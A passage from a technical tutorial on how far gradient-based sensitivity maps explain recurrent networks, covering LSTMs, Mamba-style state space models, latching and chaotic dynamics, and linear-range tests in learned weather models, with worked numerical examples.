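F_t &= \mathrm{diag}(f_t), \qquad D_t = \mathrm{diag}\big(o_t \odot (1-\tanh^2 c_t)\big)\\
K_t &= \mathrm{diag}\big(c_{t-1}\odot f_t\odot(1-f_t)\big)U_f + \mathrm{diag}\big(g_t\odot i_t\odot(1-i_t)\big)U_i + \mathrm{diag}\big(i_t\odot(1-g_t^2)\big)U_g\\
L_t &= \mathrm{diag}\big(\tanh(c_t)\odot o_t\odot(1-o_t)\big)U_o
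\end{aligned}
$$

The top left block, $F_t$, contains only the forget gate. A disturbance that takes the direct path, staying in the cell state throughout, is multiplied by the product of forget gates $f_T \odot f_{T-1} \odot \cdots \odot f_{t+1}$. The three terms of $K_t$ describe how a change in the previous cell output shifts the forget gate, the input gate and the candidate content. $L_t$ does the same for the output gate. Through these terms, a disturbance can leave the cell state, pass through the gates and return later. The full derivative sums the contributions of all routes, including the direct path. Over ten steps, there are 512 routes from one cell state to the other.

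The direct path is easy to calculate if the forget gate has the same value at every step:

| Forget gate | Left after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | $2 \times 10^{-46}$ |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

When gate values are close to 1, small differences between them greatly change how long influence lasts. A gate value of 0.9 halves the influence in about seven steps, while a value of 0.999 takes almost 700. After 1,000 steps at 0.9, the remaining influence is too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to represent, so software would return exactly zero.

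Many explanations of the LSTM stop at this product, but the routes through the gates can outweigh it. Consider an LSTM with a single cell and constant inputs that hold the forget gate at 0.9, the input gate at 0.2, the output gate and the candidate at 0.5, and the cell state at 1. Let the four recurrent weights be equal, and adjust the offsets so that the gates keep these values. The derivative of the cell state with respect to the cell state 100 steps earlier is then:

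| Recurrent weights | Derivative over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.00000005 |
| 0 (direct path only) | 0.00003 |
| 1 | 0.17 |
| 2 | about 16,000 |

The forget gate is 0.9 in every row, but with weights of 1, the indirect paths make the derivative about 6,000 times larger than the direct path alone would, and with weights of 2, the derivative explodes. The forget gate alone therefore does not determine how far back an LSTM's sensitivity reaches. Pascanu and colleagues noted in 2012 that the LSTM does not explicitly address exploding gradients.

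The original 1997 LSTM cell had no forget gate, and its connection to itself had a fixed weight of 1. An error at the end of the sequence therefore keeps the same size as it travels back along the direct path to the cell input at each time step. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, call this uniform credit assignment and state that an LSTM with a forget gate achieves it only if that gate is at or close to 1. A standard recurrent network gives more credit to recent inputs, so it tends to learn solutions that rely on them.

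The sensitivity map can vary between words even when credit at the cell input is uniform, because the derivative with respect to each word also passes through the input gate and the candidate's slope at that word's time step. If the input gate is 0.01 at "the" and 0.8 at "hate", the map can differ by a factor of about 80 between the two words, however far back they are. When the forget gates stay near 1, such differences come mainly from what the network wrote into its memory. A GRU has a similar direct path, in which the fraction of the old state kept by the update gate acts like the forget gate.

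### Linear state space models

In a state space model with fixed coefficients, $h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t$, the chain of Jacobians reduces to a power:

$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial x_t} = A^{T-t} B$$

If the output is $y_T = C h_T$, its derivative with respect to the input at step $t$ is $C A^{T-t} B$. This expression does not depend on the input values, so for a single layer of this kind, the map of a given output is the same for every sequence and depends only on the distance $T-t$. Complete models stack such layers with nonlinear functions between them, so their maps do depend on the input values.

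When $A$ is diagonal, each entry of the state fades at its own rate, and the output's derivative is a weighted sum of exponentials. Over a limited range, such a sum can fade much more slowly than a typical single exponential. With diagonal entries of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 weighted equally, 75% of the influence remains after 10 steps, 42% after 100 and 12% after 1,000, beyond which only the 0.999 entry matters.

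Stacking layers also changes the shape of the influence curve. If two linear layers each have a single state entry with $A = 0.9$ and pass it on unchanged, the influence at distance $k$ is $(k+1) \times 0.9^k$. The output is then most sensitive to the inputs eight and nine steps back, not to the latest one. Influence still decays exponentially in the long run, falling to 0.003 at 100 steps.

These state space models grew out of HiPPO, a method for compressing the whole history of a signal into a fixed number of coefficients. One version of HiPPO gives all past times equal weight by dividing the state matrix by the elapsed time $t$, so the memory changes more slowly as the history grows. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025), later models such as S4 and Mamba kept the matrix as a starting point for training but dropped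 the division by $t$. Without that division, the weight given to past times decreases exponentially with their distance from the present.

### When the coefficients depend on the input

In Mamba, the matrix $A_t$ depends on the current input, so the power becomes a product:

$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial x_t} = A_T A_{T-1} \cdots A_{t+1}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

The last factor includes the effect of $x_t$ on $A_t$, which determines how much of the older memory the layer keeps. The matrices after step $t$ depend only on their own inputs, so within one layer a disturbance can travel only along the direct path, not through the later gates. In an LSTM, by contrast, the gates also depend on the previous cell output.

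Mamba computes $A_t$ as $\exp(\Delta_t A)$, where $A$ has negative diagonal entries and $\Delta_t$ is a positive step size that depends on the input. If two entries of $A$ are −1 and −16 and the step size is 0.01, the corresponding memory entries keep 99% and 85% of their content at each step. After 100 steps, the first still has 37% and the second about a ten-millionth. If a token has a step size of 5, less than 1% remains even in the first entry, so all earlier tokens appear darker in the map. The memory barely changes when the step size is near zero.

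Wang, Cai and colleagues proved a bound for such layers. They assume that $A_t$ is diagonal with entries strictly between 0 and 1, that the coefficients vary smoothly with the input, and that the inputs stay within a bounded, closed set. If $A_{\max}$ is the largest entry at any step, then

$$\left|\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_s}\right| = O\big(e^{-\kappa (t-s)}\big), \qquad \kappa = \Theta\big(\log(1/A_{\max})\big)$$

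This is the norm bound again, with $A_{\max}$ as $r$, and it holds for both fixed and input-dependent coefficients. The theorem gives only an upper limit on influence, and that limit can fall slowly. With $A_{\max} = 0.9999$, it falls by only 10% over 1,000 steps. How quickly influence fades in a real model has to be measured.

Wang, Cai and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the derivative against distance for Mamba models of several sizes. The plots fell in a roughly straight line before and throughout training. Because the decay is present before training, they conclude that the design at least partly causes it. They also point out that the usual starting values for $A$, negative integers, make the decay faster.

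Two other experiments in the same work do not use derivatives. In one, a model had to retrieve a statement hidden in a long document. The statement was deliberately false so that the model could not answer from general knowledge. Mamba-Codestral-7B was more accurate when the statement was near the end of the document than when it was near the beginning. Mistral-7B, a transformer, performed about equally well at every position.

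The other experiment used small images, which the models read pixel by pixel as a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Wang, Cai and colleagues added noise to the first or last 32 tokens and measured the classification accuracy:

| Model | No noise | Noise in first 32 | Noise in last 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67.4% | 65.8% | 12.6% |
| RWKV | 47.4% | 46.6% | 15.0% |
| H3 | 65.4% | 65.4% | 56.9% |
| Transformer | 58.0% | 44.7% | 53.5% |

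The theorem applies to recurrent models such as Mamba, RWKV and H3. Noise in the last 3% of the sequence reduces Mamba's accuracy almost to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, while noise at the beginning hardly affects it. H3 shows the same tendency much more weakly, so models that share a bound on the decay can still differ in how strongly they favor recent inputs. In Mamba, the late noise may also erase the memory of earlier pixels if it produces large step sizes. The experiment does not separate this effect from the corruption of the last pixels.

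A modification to the model gives more direct evidence that fading harms recall. Wang, Cai and colleagues fixed one entry of $A_t$ at exactly 1, a value the theorem doesn't cover, so that the content it controls never fades. They tested two-layer Mamba models on recalling the value paired with a given key after reading a list of key-value pairs. With 256 pairs, accuracy rose from 36% to 56%. Also fixing another entry at 0 and using four layers raised it to 82%. The entry at 0 counters the tendency of token representations to become too similar in deep models, which is a separate problem from fading.

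The theorem covers one layer at a time, and the example with two linear layers shows that stacking can at least postpone the decay. According to Song's *The Cost of Long Memory* (2026), Wang and Xue found in 2023 that memory also decays exponentially in stacked state space models.

### What steady contraction costs

Song proves a bound for a broader class of recurrent networks, including nonlinear ones. The inputs are independent random numbers from a normal distribution, the norm of the state's Jacobian never exceeds $\rho < 1$, and two constants $K$ and $M$ limit the derivatives of the state with respect to the input and of the output with respect to the state. The average influence of the input at lag $j$, where lag 1 is the current input, then satisfies

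$$|\beta_j| \le M K \rho^{\,j-1} \qquad \text{for } j \ge 2$$

Song defines $\beta_j$ as the average product of the output and the corresponding input. For normally distributed inputs, this equals the average derivative of the output with respect to that input, so $\beta_j$ is an entry of the sensitivity map averaged over random sequences.

The geometric form is the same as in the norm bound. What Song adds is the price in forecasting accuracy. Suppose that the quantity to forecast depends on the past with weights that fall as a power of the lag, $c\,j^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$. Such weights eventually exceed any geometric bound. To get the forecasting error down to a small value $\tau$, the network must satisfy

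$$-\ln \rho \;\le\; C'\,\tau^{1/(2\alpha-1)}\,\ln(e/\tau)$$

If $\alpha$ is 1.5, making the error a hundred times smaller requires $-\ln\rho$ to be roughly ten times smaller, ignoring the logarithmic factor, as when $\rho$ rises from 0.9 to 0.99. This is necessary but not sufficient, because a network with $\rho$ close to 1 can still forecast badly.

Song fitted the same state space model, with a fixed $\rho$, to three targets. The model left 0.0007% of the variance unexplained for a target that faded exponentially at the rate $\rho$, 1.1% for one that faded as a power of the lag, and 4.5% for one that faded exponentially but more slowly than $\rho$. The difficulty therefore depends on how long the target's memory is relative to the network's, not on whether its decay is exponential. Song notes that the theorem may not cover models such as Mamba, because their rate of contraction can vary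 with the input.

Some newer recurrent layers do not fade by distance in the same way. Nguyen, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *MuonSSM*, set out the update rules of several designs side by side. In DeltaNet, the memory is a matrix, and each token writes a value under a key. Before the new value goes in, the update multiplies the old memory by

$$I - \beta_t\,u_t u_t^\top$$

where $u_t$ is the key and $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the update. With a key of length 1 and $\beta_t = 1$, this removes whatever the memory held under that key and leaves the content under perpendicular keys untouched. An early token can thus keep its full influence for thousands of steps, until a later token writes under a similar key. The norm of this factor is 1, so the bound $C r^k$ allows influence to last but does not guarantee it. Gated DeltaNet multiplies the factor by a gate $\alpha_t$ of at most 1, which brings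 back fading with distance.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that these products can still make gradients vanish over many tokens. Their design adds a second memory that shrinks by a constant factor $\gamma$ per step. If $\gamma$ is close to 1, some influence survives in the second memory even when it has vanished from the main one.

### Large derivatives that cannot tell time steps apart

Preserving the size of the derivatives does not guarantee that the state keeps the inputs distinct. The reason lies in the Jacobian for the whole sequence that Dobson and Ragni study:

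$$J_T = \left[\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial x_1}\;\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial x_2}\;\cdots\;\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial x_T}\right]$$

The matrix $J_T$ has $d$ rows, one for each hidden unit, and $nT$ columns, one for each entry of each input. The rank of a matrix, which is the number of independent directions in its output, cannot exceed its number of rows, so the rank of $J_T$ is at most $d$, however long the sequence.

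Suppose a network with 200 hidden units reads 100 words, each embedded as 60 numbers, so its input has 6,000 entries. At least 5,800 independent combinations of small changes to those entries leave the final state, and any score computed from it, unchanged to first order. For example, the effect of a small change to an early word may cancel the effect of a small change to a later one.

The limit applies to sensitivity maps too. Every map of a score computed from $h_T$ is a weighted sum of the $d$ rows of $J_T$. The three-step network has one hidden unit, so $J_T$ has a single row, (0.178, 0.453, 0.907), and any score computed from $h_3$ has a map with these proportions. Raising $x_1$ by 0.0255 has the same effect on the state as raising $x_2$ by 0.01, so the change in $h_3$ does not show which input changed.

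In practice the useful number of directions is often much lower than $d$. Dobson and Ragni measure it by the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1 has a rank of 4 but a stable rank of only 1.03, because one direction dominates.

Dobson and Ragni compared networks with 200 hidden units over 100 time steps. In an ordinary untrained network, the stable rank soon stopped rising, and only a few recent steps had much influence. They also tested orthogonal networks, in which the recurrent matrix only rotates or reflects the state and so preserves its length. Their derivatives stayed a similar size across time, but the stable rank still levelled off well below 200. Dobson and Ragni's explanation is that inputs from different time steps come to push the state in similar directions.

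A heatmap reduces the derivatives at each time step to a single magnitude, so it cannot show whether changes to two words have distinguishable effects on the state. Both words may appear bright even when those effects are nearly the same. Checking this requires comparing the directions of the words' blocks in $J_T$.

Training can also reverse the usual pattern. After training on the adding problem, which requires adding two marked numbers from a long sequence, the ordinary network had steady derivatives for about the last ten steps and sharply larger ones for earlier inputs. A map of this network would emphasise the earlier inputs, even though the network had not learned to use them to solve the task.

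To address this, Dobson and Ragni built a network that shifts its whole state down by one block at each step and writes the new input into the free block at the top. Each time step has its own place in the state, and before training the stable rank grew steadily with the length of the sequence. This network solved the adding problem at lengths of 100 and 250, and a copying task with delays of 100 and 250 steps. The orthogonal network solved none of these, but it came close on the copying task with the shorter delay before its performance collapsed again, so a lack of distinct directions may not be the whole reason for its failure. The shifting network's state has to grow with the length of the sequence, so longer sequences require more memory and computation. Dobson and Ragni did not test LSTMs or GRUs.

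In *WaveSSM*, Solozabal, Bojkovic and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in state space models with fixed coefficients. Such a model adds all past inputs into one state using the same fading weights, so separate stretches of a signal overlap in the state. In WaveSSM, each entry of the state instead represents its own limited period of the past. They tested it on signals of 4,000 steps, where the model had to retrieve between 2 and 20 marked stretches and then perform an operation such as adding them. Its error was roughly a tenth of S4's, which supports the idea that a memory must keep past inputs separate as well as retain them for a long time.

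### Why clipping leaves the map unchanged

Gradient clipping is the usual remedy for exploding gradients in training. In the version that Pascanu and colleagues proposed, if the weight gradient is longer than a threshold, the training program scales it down to that length before updating the weights. This preserves the direction of the update but prevents a single huge gradient from changing the weights too much.

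Gradient clipping limits how far the weights move in one update. It does not change the function that the network computes with a given set of weights, and a sensitivity map consists of derivatives of that function. If a trained network multiplies disturbances by 1.1 at each step, the derivative for an input 100 steps back can be about 14,000 times larger than the derivative for the last input, whether or not training used clipping. Clipping can affect the map only indirectly, by leading training to different weights.

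Someone might also clip the map itself to make it easier to read. Capping each value at a maximum makes all inputs whose values exceed it look equally important, while scaling all the values down by a common factor has no effect on a heatmap that divides by its largest value.

Pascanu and colleagues also tried a penalty that acts on the Jacobians. It pushes the weights towards values that keep the error signal the same size as it travels back. They tested it on a task where the network must report the order of two symbols, one near the beginning of a long sequence and one near the middle. Without the penalty, training failed on sequences longer than 20 steps, even with clipping. Training with both clipping and the penalty succeeded every time on sequences of up to 200 steps.

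Pascanu and colleagues note that by making the state more sensitive to its past, the penalty also makes the output more sensitive to all the inputs in between, including irrelevant ones. The network then has to learn to ignore those. Until it does, a bright value at a distant time step on the map may reflect the penalty more than the network's use of that input.

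## One trajectory and how far its linear approximation reaches

Each Jacobian in the chain depends on the states of one run, so a sensitivity map describes only that run's trajectory and others close to it. How close they must be varies greatly between networks, and even between inputs to the same network.

### The first-order term and the interactions it omits

A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by adding up a constant, a linear term, a quadratic term and so on. If each input $x_t$ changes by $\delta_t$, the target score becomes

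$$S(x+\delta) = S(x) + \sum_t \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_t}\,\delta_t + \frac{1}{2}\sum_s\sum_t \delta_s^\top\,\frac{\partial^2 S}{\partial x_s\,\partial x_t}\,\delta_t + \dots$$

The sensitivity map supplies the derivatives in the first sum, which is the linear prediction. The double sum is the second-order term.

When $s = t$, the second-order term describes how the derivative with respect to an input changes as that input changes. In the three-step example, setting $x_1$ to zero lowers $h_3$ by 0.107, while the linear prediction is a drop of 0.089. Adding the second-order term changes the prediction to 0.113, which reduces the error from 0.018 to 0.006.

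Where $s \neq t$, the term describes interactions between time steps, such as a negation and the word it negates. Let $n$ be 1 if a sentence contains "not" and 0 otherwise, let $g$ be the same indicator for "good", and let the score be $S = g(1-2n)$. "Good" scores 1 and "not good" scores −1. At "not good", the derivative of $S$ is −2 with respect to $n$ and −1 with respect to $g$. The linear approximation is exact when either word is removed alone. When both are removed, it predicts a score of −1 + 2 + 1 = 2, but the actual score is 0. The second-order term is −2, which accounts for the difference.

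The map reflects the negation, because the derivative for "good" is 1 when the word stands alone and −1 after "not". But it does not show why the sign changes. The score $S = 2 - 2n - g$ gives "not good" the same value and the same two derivatives, even though the words do not interact in that formula.

How such interactions arise depends on the architecture. In an Elman network they come from the curvature of tanh. With one unit and recurrent weight $u$,

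$$\frac{\partial^2 h_2}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2} = -2\,h_2\,(1-h_2^2)\;u\,(1-h_1^2)$$

so the interaction is zero when $h_2$ is 0 and weak when either state is saturated. In an LSTM, the previous cell output sets the input gate, and the gate multiplies the new content, so "not" can directly change how much of "good" enters the memory. Within a single state space layer with fixed coefficients, all second derivatives are zero, and the linear prediction is exact for changes of any size. Mamba's coefficients depend on the input, which brings interactions back, since $x_2$ sets how much of the memory of $x_1$ the layer keeps.

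A table of all the interactions is too large to read. A review of a hundred words, with an embedding of 60 numbers per word, has 6,000 first derivatives but 36 million second derivatives, about half of them duplicates.

### A memory that resists change

For some networks, a second-order term would not help much. A single tanh unit with a recurrent weight above 1 can hold one bit of information, like a latch. Let $h_t = \tanh(1.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$ with $h_0 = 0$ and inputs 2, 0 and 0. The states are 0.964, 0.895 and 0.872, and the derivatives of $h_3$ with respect to the three inputs are about 0.008, 0.071 and 0.239.

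The map is darkest at $x_1$, although $x_1$ is the only reason that $h_3$ is not zero. The other two inputs are already zero, so removing them changes nothing. Changing $x_1$ gives these results:

| $x_1$ | Linear prediction of $h_3$ | Actual $h_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| 1 | 0.865 | 0.840 |
| 0.5 | 0.861 | 0.716 |
| 0.1 | 0.858 | 0.219 |
| 0 | 0.857 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.842 | −0.872 |

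Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers $h_3$ by 0.872, nearly 60 times the fall of 0.015 that the derivative predicts. Adding the second-order term raises the predicted fall only to 0.048.

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) analysed this kind of unit in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*. With zero input and a recurrent weight above 1, it has two attractors, states to which nearby states return. With a weight of 1.5, they are at about 0.859 and −0.859. Every positive state moves towards the first and every negative state towards the second, so zero is the boundary between their basins of attraction, the sets of states that lead to each attractor.

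The latch resists noise. If the recurrent weight is above 1, later inputs smaller than a threshold set by that weight can never flip the sign of the state, however many arrive. The threshold is about 0.208 for a weight of 1.5. Larger inputs of the opposite sign flip the state if they last long enough.

This resistance makes the derivative small. The memory is robust because each step shrinks small disturbances, and the derivative with respect to an early input measures how much of a small disturbance is left at the end. Bengio and colleagues proved more generally that if the inputs keep a network robustly latched to an attractor, the derivative of the current state with respect to an early state tends to zero as time passes. "Robustly latched" means that the state stays in the part of the attractor's basin where each step shrinks small disturbances, which excludes areas near the boundary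 where they can still grow. In the one-unit example, disturbances shrink only while the state is above 0.577 or below −0.577.

The contrast grows as more zeros follow the first input. After 20 steps, the derivative of the state with respect to $x_1$ is about a billionth, but setting $x_1$ to zero still changes the state from 0.859 to 0.

In one experiment, Bengio and colleagues fixed the recurrent weight at 1.25 and trained only the first few input values to give the final state the desired sign despite noise at all later steps. Training therefore followed the derivatives of the error with respect to those inputs, which are the entries of a sensitivity map multiplied by a common factor. Large early inputs of the right sign solve the task, but training rarely found them when the sequence was long.

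### The same weights at a basin boundary

With the same weights, the latch can also produce an exploding map, like the earlier network with a recurrent weight of 2. If all the inputs are zero, the state stays at zero and each step back multiplies the derivative by 1.5. The derivative of $h_{20}$ with respect to $x_1$ is then $1.5^{19}$, or about 2,200. Since $h_{20}$ cannot leave the range from −1 to 1, the linear prediction can hold only for very small changes:

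| $x_1$ | Linear prediction of $h_{20}$ | Actual $h_{20}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.222 | 0.215 |
| 0.001 | 2.22 | 0.814 |
| 0.01 | 22.2 | 0.858 |

Plotting $h_{20}$ against $x_1$ shows why one map vanishes and the other explodes. The curve looks almost like a step, flat at −0.859 on the left and at 0.859 on the right, with a steep rise around zero. An input of 2 is on the flat part, where the derivative is about a billionth, while an input of 0 is on the steep part. Neither derivative gives the height of the step, which is 1.72.

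A derivative also does not show how far an input is from the nearest point where the outcome changes abruptly. In the latch with inputs 2, 0 and 0, the derivative for $x_2$ is 0.071. Lowering $x_2$ to −1.4 leaves $h_2$ slightly above zero, and the state climbs back towards 0.859 if the later inputs are zero. At −1.5, $h_2$ is slightly below zero, and the state goes to −0.859 instead. The boundary is at $x_2 = −1.446$, and finding it requires running the network with changed inputs.

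Bengio and colleagues made a similar point about training. A change in the weights might move the state into a better basin, but the gradient does not reflect that possibility.

### Chaotic networks

In the latch, the derivative explodes only for inputs that keep the state near the boundary. In a chaotic network, small disturbances grow even though the states stay bounded, so the derivative explodes for almost every input.

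Bengio and colleagues left the chaotic case open in 1994. Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021), in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, proved two theorems that cover standard recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs:

- If the network converges to a stable state or a stable cycle, the derivative of the final state with respect to an early one vanishes exponentially, from every starting point in the basin.
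- If the network has a chaotic attractor, the derivative grows exponentially for almost every starting point in its basin.

The theorems hold with or without external input, but they concern the limit of infinitely long runs, so the derivative may behave differently over a sequence of 50 words. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) similarly cautions that transformers, with roughly 6 to 100 layers, have too few for attractors and Lyapunov exponents in the strict sense.

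Exploding derivatives affect the pattern of a map as well as its scale. Suppose a disturbance of the state is multiplied at each step by 1.2 in one direction and by 0.9 in a perpendicular direction. After 30 steps, the first component has grown 237-fold and the second has shrunk to 4%. The derivative with respect to the early state therefore points almost entirely along the growing direction, even if the target score depends equally on both directions at the end. Two target scores, such as tomorrow's temperature and wind, then have nearly proportional derivatives at the early steps. The early part of the map shows which disturbances grow fastest, but little that is specific to the chosen score.

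The range over which the linear prediction holds also shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. If disturbances double at each step and the prediction fails once a disturbance reaches 0.1, then a change made 20 steps earlier must be smaller than one ten-millionth for the prediction to hold.

Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, use a simple function to illustrate why an exact derivative can then be useless:

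$$l(x) = 0.1\,\sin(xw/\pi) + (x/10)^2 + 0.1$$

The function consists of a smooth bowl with ripples on it, and $w$ sets how close together the ripples are. With $w = 100$, the bowl has a slope of 0.1 at $x = 5$. The ripples change the value of the function by at most 0.1, but their slope ranges from $-3.2$ to $3.2$. The derivative at a point near 5 therefore depends mainly on where that point falls on a ripple. It is correct, but it doesn't indicate how the function changes if $x$ moves by 1.

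Metz and colleagues found such ripples in several simulations. In one, a neural network controls a walking robot. They varied the network's weights along a line and plotted the loss. The curve was smooth with few time steps and became jagged with more. In another simulation, discs of two sizes settle into a box, and the derivative measures how the final energy changes with the diameter of the smaller discs. The energy averaged over many random starting positions varied smoothly with the diameter, but the derivatives from individual runs varied more widely as the number of steps grew. This test resembles an input derivative more closely than the robot test does, because the experimenter chooses the diameter.

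Their further claim that LSTMs and GRUs gain stability by losing the ability to model chaotic relationships is too strong. Mikhaeil and colleagues include both architectures in their theorem about chaotic attractors and argue that switching to an LSTM does not solve the problem. The derivative of the one-cell LSTM in the previous section also exploded with recurrent weights of 2, so gates alone do not prevent growth.

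In a September 2026 preprint, *Large Distant Gradients Need Not Be Reliable*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues raise a different concern about large distant derivatives. They study forecasting networks that train on their own predictions over many steps. The error at a distant step has a part that the network could learn to predict and a part that is noise. Backpropagation multiplies both by the same Jacobians, so a large gradient may be mostly amplified noise. In a synthetic system where they could measure the two parts, the gradients grew with distance while the proportion of signal fell. Beyond 24 steps, each step added more noise than signal to the total.

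They then tested eight real and simulated data sets, including brain recordings and weather. For each forecast step, they checked whether a small weight update along that step's gradient would reduce the error on unseen data. On most data sets, the gradients grew while their usefulness fluctuated or turned negative. On others, including the weather data, the growing gradients stayed mostly useful.

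These are gradients of a training loss, so the result does not apply directly to sensitivity maps. The noise enters through the difference between forecast and observation, which is absent from a map of a class score. But both calculations use the same kind of Jacobians, which amplify whatever passes through them. A bright value at a distant time step is therefore evidence of amplification, but it does not by itself establish that the amplified input carries useful information.

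### How far linear predictions held in weather models

Weather forecasting offers measurements of how far the linear approximation reaches. Many learned weather models are recurrent in the sense used here, because they feed each forecast back in as input for the next. GraphCast, for example, takes two states of the atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later. The two most recent states serve as its hidden state.

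The basic test compares the linear prediction, which is the Jacobian times a chosen change in the initial weather, with the difference between actual forecasts made with and without that change. *Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts* (2020) applies this test to a neural network, using the disturbance that grows most under the linear prediction and scaling it up and down. The two results agreed reasonably well for small disturbances.

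Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, measured how the agreement changes with the length of the run. Their main model, JAX-GCM, computes the atmosphere from physical equations, not with a trained network, but the program can backpropagate through it in the same way. The inputs were the strengths of five bands of ocean cooling, held constant throughout each run. The target was a measure of how far land temperatures were from a desired climate. They compared the backpropagated derivatives with the effect of raising and lowering each band by 1 °C, for 16 combinations of season, starting strength and target:

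| Length of run | Correlation between the two | Median angle between the two gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.91 | 5–6° |
| 14 days | 0.87 | 8–9° |
| 28 days | 0.49 | 41–45° |

Up to two weeks, the backpropagated derivatives pointed in the right direction but were 8 to 17% too small. At 28 days, their direction was off by 9° to 86°, depending on the case, and the sign was sometimes wrong for three of the five bands. According to Dubey and colleagues, disturbances in the mid-latitude atmosphere take roughly a week to grow by a factor of about 2.7, a time called the Lyapunov horizon. The derivatives therefore remained informative for about two horizons and had become unreliable by four.

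The comparison is more lenient than the basic test because raising and lowering an input by the same amount and taking the difference cancels the second-order term, which is substantial here because the target contains squared temperature errors. Good agreement therefore shows that the derivative has about the right direction and size, but a prediction for a 1 °C change in one direction could be less accurate. Dubey and colleagues tested this more directly in an 8-day run, varying the equatorial band from 0 to −4 °C in steps of 0.05 °C. The target followed a nearly straight line whose slope was close to the backpropagated one, with small irregular deviations of about 1% of the target's range.

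Those deviations also show why such checks need a suitable step size. When Dubey and colleagues estimated the slope from pairs of runs only 0.1 °C apart, the deviations obscured the trend, and 5 of the 79 estimates had the wrong sign. With a step of 1 °C, the estimates formed a smooth curve about 12% above the backpropagated slope. *WRF-JAX v1.1.28* (2026), which presents a regional weather model that supports backpropagation, describes other pitfalls. The derivative follows whichever branch of the program the original run took, such as the one for rain or for no rain, but a large change can switch branches. Rounding errors can hide the effect of a very small change. The two slopes can therefore disagree even when the backpropagation is correct.

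Dubey and colleagues could still optimise with unreliable gradients, up to a point. With 30-day segments, the variation between the gradients from three slightly different starting states exceeded their average in 20 of 24 segments, yet the procedure still removed 95% of the land warming. With 50-day segments, it removed 46%. An optimiser computes a new gradient after each step, so later steps can correct earlier errors, which is not possible with a single sensitivity map.

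*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports that small differences between GraphCast forecasts double about once a day from the third day until they reach their maximum size. At that rate, a difference would grow by a factor of about 500 million between day 3 and day 32. A change small enough for the linear prediction to hold over the whole period would be smaller than the rounding error of 32-bit numbers. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) nevertheless computes gradients through GraphCast forecasts of up to 32 days, or 128 steps, and uses them to optimise forecasts. As in the climate experiment, gradients that are useful for optimisation do not show that the linear prediction holds for changes of a realistic size.

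The linear range of a learned model may also differ from that of the real atmosphere. In the atmosphere, the smaller a disturbance is, the faster it grows at first. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) finds that learned weather models lack this butterfly effect, even when their forecasts are accurate. GraphCast is still chaotic, but its small errors do not show the rapid initial growth seen in detailed physical models. A sensitivity map might therefore describe such a network accurately over a longer period than any map could describe the atmosphere, and so might be misleading about the weather.

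When the physical equations are available, researchers can check a network's derivatives directly. *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (2026) does this for a simulated fluid. It takes the mean temperature of a region after 20 forecast steps as the target and compares the network's derivatives with reference derivatives from an adjoint model, the standard tool for backpropagating through physical equations.

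### Inputs that cannot change slightly

Words occupy isolated points in the embedding space, so a slightly changed word vector generally matches no word. A medical record may also mark a diagnosis only as 0 or 1. For such inputs, even the smallest possible change may be too large for the linear approximation to be accurate.

The derivative can still give an estimate for replacing one word with another. If $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ are the two word vectors, the linear prediction is

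$$S_{\text{new}} \approx S_{\text{old}} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_t}\,(e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})$$

One backward pass is enough to estimate the effect of putting any vocabulary word at any position, which makes the formula attractive for finding promising replacements. The accuracy of each estimate depends on how far the replacement is from the original word, relative to the linear range.

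Suppose the latch takes words as input with one-number embeddings, where "love" is 2, "like" is 1, "dislike" is −1, "hate" is −2, and neutral words are 0. For "love this film", the inputs are 2, 0 and 0, and the final state is 0.872. The formula predicts 0.842 if "hate" replaces "love", but the actual state is −0.872. The formula ranks the replacements correctly, with "hate" lowering the final state most and "like" least, but it gets the sizes of the changes wrong. Judging by the predicted sizes alone, a reader would conclude that the first word hardly matters. The order is right because the latch's output always rises with its input, and it could be wrong in a network whose output rises and falls.

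The directions of the changes matter as well as their sizes. If entry 17 of every word vector in a vocabulary were 0.4, no replacement could alter that entry, so its derivative would have no bearing on what would happen with a different word. But a derivative of 3 would still add 9 to the sum of squares for that word in a heatmap. Real embeddings are less extreme, but the words may vary much more in some directions than in others, and the sum of squares counts all directions equally. The replacement formula avoids this particular problem because it uses only the directions that lead to actual words.

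### What averaging many maps gains and hides

A single map describes a single trajectory, but maps can be averaged over many inputs. The mean derivative for time step $t$ is the rate at which the mean score would change if every sequence received the same small change at that step. Song's coefficients $\beta_j$ in the previous section are averages of this kind.

Averaging helps when individual trajectories add irregular variation to a common pattern. Dubey and colleagues computed the same gradient for 12 starting states of the atmosphere. For runs of 7 and 14 days, individual gradients deviated from the average by about 5.5° and 9°, so one run was nearly as good as twelve. At 28 days the deviation was 41°, and 8 of the 12 gradients had a negative entry for at least one band, whereas every entry was positive in the shorter runs.

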